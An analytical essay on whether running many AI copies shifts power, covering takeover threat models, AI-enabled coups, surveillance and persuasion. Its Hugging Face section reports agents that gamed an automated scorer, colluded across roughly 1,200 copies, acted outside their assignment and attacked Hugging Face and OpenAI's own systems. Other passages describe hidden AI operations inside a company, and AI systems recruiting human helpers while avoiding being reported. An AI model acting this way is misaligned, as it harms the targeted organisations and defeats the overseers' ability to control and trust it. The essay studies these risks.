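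A bigger problem for AI copies is that they depend on people for electricity and hardware. The Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 draw about 7 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. People run those stations, repair the power lines and replace failed chips. Copies that defeated humanity before machines could do this work would soon lose their electricity. There are still far too few humanoid robots to take it over.

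Karnofsky argues that people will build robots and let AI systems operate them because it will be profitable. If so, AI systems' dependence on human workers protects people only temporarily. He expects some warning signs while that dependence lasts, but notes that revolutions can start very quickly once people see a chance of success.

Having many copies would help an AI system find human allies. Suppose one person in 100,000 would agree to rent a server for an AI system without asking questions. A system that contacted ten million people would find about a hundred. But the other 9,999,900 could report it, so this works only if the messages look harmless to nearly everyone who refuses.

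Team experiments cast doubt on the premise of shared aims. Copies of OpenAI's o3 withheld information from one another even when researchers had told them to maximise the group's revenue. Copies of different companies' models have even less in common. Karnofsky accepts that rival AI systems might keep one another in check, but only if each stays loyal to its owner. If they all sided with one another, the number of owners would make no difference.

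### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

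Because of an error, many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to complete. They looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent organised much of the effort, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own exercises.

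These agents cooperated far better than the copies of o3, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began soon joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes one agent that refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. The incident is strong evidence that copies with a common problem can form a large group without instructions. It is weaker evidence that they would unite to overpower people, since these agents were trying to pass a test and rarely tried to deceive anyone except the scorer.

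METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even in a very long run. Some experiments ended the run of the agent that tried them, so a lone agent could not have used the results. As with repeated attempts at a problem, only one agent had to succeed, because the rest of the group could then exploit its discovery. One agent found the first important weakness at Hugging Face, another confirmed it, and within hours hundreds were using it.

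But the incident doesn't show how much of what the agents did was due to their number and how much to their skill, because nobody gave the same exercises to ten agents or to 1,200 copies of a weaker model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model was an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and that persistence may have mattered as much as the number of copies. The agents also got into conflicts and never achieved their main goal, and METR finds it hard to tell how much of their coordination was useful.

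Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise, but they shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI was running no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, and their many messages evidently did not correct the error.

All the agents ran on computers OpenAI provided. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs ended, including those of the main coordinators, and Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access the next day. The attack went on for days even though people still controlled the hardware. OpenAI also reports that agents broke into more of its own systems after that date.

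Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, is the most alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She imagines agents that maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company and bring newer models into it, while the company hands over more and more of its work. Governments and armies might eventually depend on systems that the hidden group controls. In this scenario people supply the chips, the better models and the positions of trust, so the number of copies only partly explains the agents' power.

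### Replacing the people who can refuse

AI systems that always obey could threaten people too. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize control of a country. It points out that even dictators rely on people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A leader could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone at an AI company could also build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or keep the most powerful systems for a few insiders.

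The number of AI copies matters most for replacing staff. Forethought focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. A ruler would need that level of skill to outwit an army, but much less to replace clerks and tax officials.

Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 200 people, each with an independent 1% chance of stopping it. The chance that nobody stops it is 13%. If AI takes over 180 of the posts and always obeys, the chance rises to 82%. Real people do not decide independently, since one refusal may encourage others and fear may silence everyone, but in either case the ruler's job is easier with fewer people to persuade.

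Copies of one model are likely to obey together or refuse together. A ruler could learn how a million of them would respond by testing a few in advance, which is impossible with a million soldiers. The same uniformity could protect people if the developer had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring their AI systems to follow the law. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's training determines how all the systems respond.

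The tasks that AI can't do limit a ruler's power as well as economic output. If drones fly themselves but people still refuel and repair them, the mechanics can refuse to work. Running more copies of the AI doesn't remove this check, but partial automation may still help the ruler. If AI replaces 900 of 1,000 officers, the same budget can pay the remaining 100 ten times as much for their loyalty.

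Refusal may matter most with nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control has been necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow the same disobedience. It suggests that countries might be safer if they insisted that their enemies also keep people in control.

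An automated army would also be vulnerable to hacking in a way that a human army is not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that hackers could take control of such an army, whereas other kinds of attack would only disable it. If all the machines ran the same model, one flaw might affect them all. Businesses already face a milder version of this problem, because a failure at one AI provider could affect many companies at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together handled 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces.

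### Watching everyone

Large numbers of AI copies could change surveillance even if no copy were especially clever. Without AI, a secret police force would need an enormous staff to read everyone's messages. If 50 million people each wrote 5,000 tokens a day, one Blackwell rack could read all of it in about half a day, based on Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6. This estimate assumes that the texts came in batches of 8,000 tokens and that the model wrote almost nothing in response.

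The state would still need access to the messages, and it would need people to act on the results. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would have 50,000 false alarms to investigate. They could have other copies check the alarms, but those copies might make the same mistakes. Or they could punish people without checking, which takes less effort and may frighten the population just as well.

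*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different political regimes and found that features supporting authoritarian rule don't necessarily require accurate or advanced AI. These features include the combination of large amounts of personal data, overreliance on automated decisions, and weak oversight. The role of weak oversight suggests that a ruler's freedom to use such systems may matter more than how good they are.

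### Share and total

According to Chan and colleagues, the checks within and between states and companies work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". Such an advantage is relative, so a company that runs ten times as many AI copies may gain no power over its rivals if they have also increased their copies tenfold.

| | One company's copies | Everyone else's copies | Company's share |
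|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 million | 9 million | 10% |
| Everyone runs ten times as many | 10 million | 90 million | 10% |
| Only the company does | 10 million | 9 million | 53% |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using roughly 11 to 15% of the world's installed AI computing power at the end of 2025. Karnofsky thinks AI systems that escape human control could be more dangerous in a world with few AI systems than in one with many, because the first system to copy itself widely would have little competition for servers.

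However, equal growth doesn't always leave the balance unchanged. Suppose attackers and defenders separately search a program that has 100 security flaws. Each side finds the same share of the flaws, and the defenders fix the ones they find before anyone attacks.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attackers find |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

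More searching by both sides helps the attackers at first, but beyond the halfway point it helps the defenders. The defenders do even better if both sides use the same model, because they will tend to find the flaws the attackers would have found. They do worse if their organisation takes weeks to install each fix. Chan and colleagues note that human procedures can slow defenders in this way, even though cyberattack and defence both happen mostly on computers.

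Biology is less favourable to defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Ten times as many AI copies on each side would therefore probably help attackers more than defenders.

A small lead can also grow. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. This advantage would come mostly from better models, though more copies might help produce them. The spread of technology could help rivals catch up, since open models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones. But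 if progress were that fast, they might not catch up in time.

An actor with most of the world's computing power would not automatically rule the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. One such explanation is that AI copies could replace the people who might refuse orders, including the officials and police that courts and parliaments rely on to carry out their decisions.

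### Persuasion one conversation at a time

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of AI's influence over individuals. In three of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed the policy by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

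| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's advantage over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

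AI's persuasive advantage over expert debaters seems to come partly from how much more text it can produce in the same conversation. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

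Running many copies at once would make such conversations extremely cheap. Each took the AI roughly 1,900 words, or about 2,500 tokens. At Kimi K2.6's price, the output for 50 million conversations would cost about $500,000, and at GPT-5.5's price just under $4 million, excluding input and any hidden reasoning. On Epoch AI's estimate for short prompts, a single Blackwell rack could write it all in four days. Human canvassers would need about 1.5 million working days. (The study didn't test Kimi K2.6, so it might be less persuasive.)

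But each conversation also takes 14 minutes of a voter's time, and the study's participants were paid. If 2% of 50 million voters agreed to talk and responded like the participants, the immediate effect of 12.9 points on each of them would shift the average across all 50 million by about a quarter of a point. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points, which would shift the average by only 0.04. Once the 2% had talked, running more copies would achieve nothing unless they could persuade more people to start a conversation.

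Repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen the effect, but the study didn't test this. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a company that runs a popular one wouldn't have to find an audience. A campaign to persuade only a few powerful officials wouldn't need many copies, but it would need access to those officials and arguments that work on people who may have much more at stake than £1.

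If opposing campaigns reach the same voters with equally persuasive AI systems, much of the effect may cancel out, however many copies each side runs. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems could still influence the result by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. A supplier used by both campaigns could therefore favour one of them without running extra copies.
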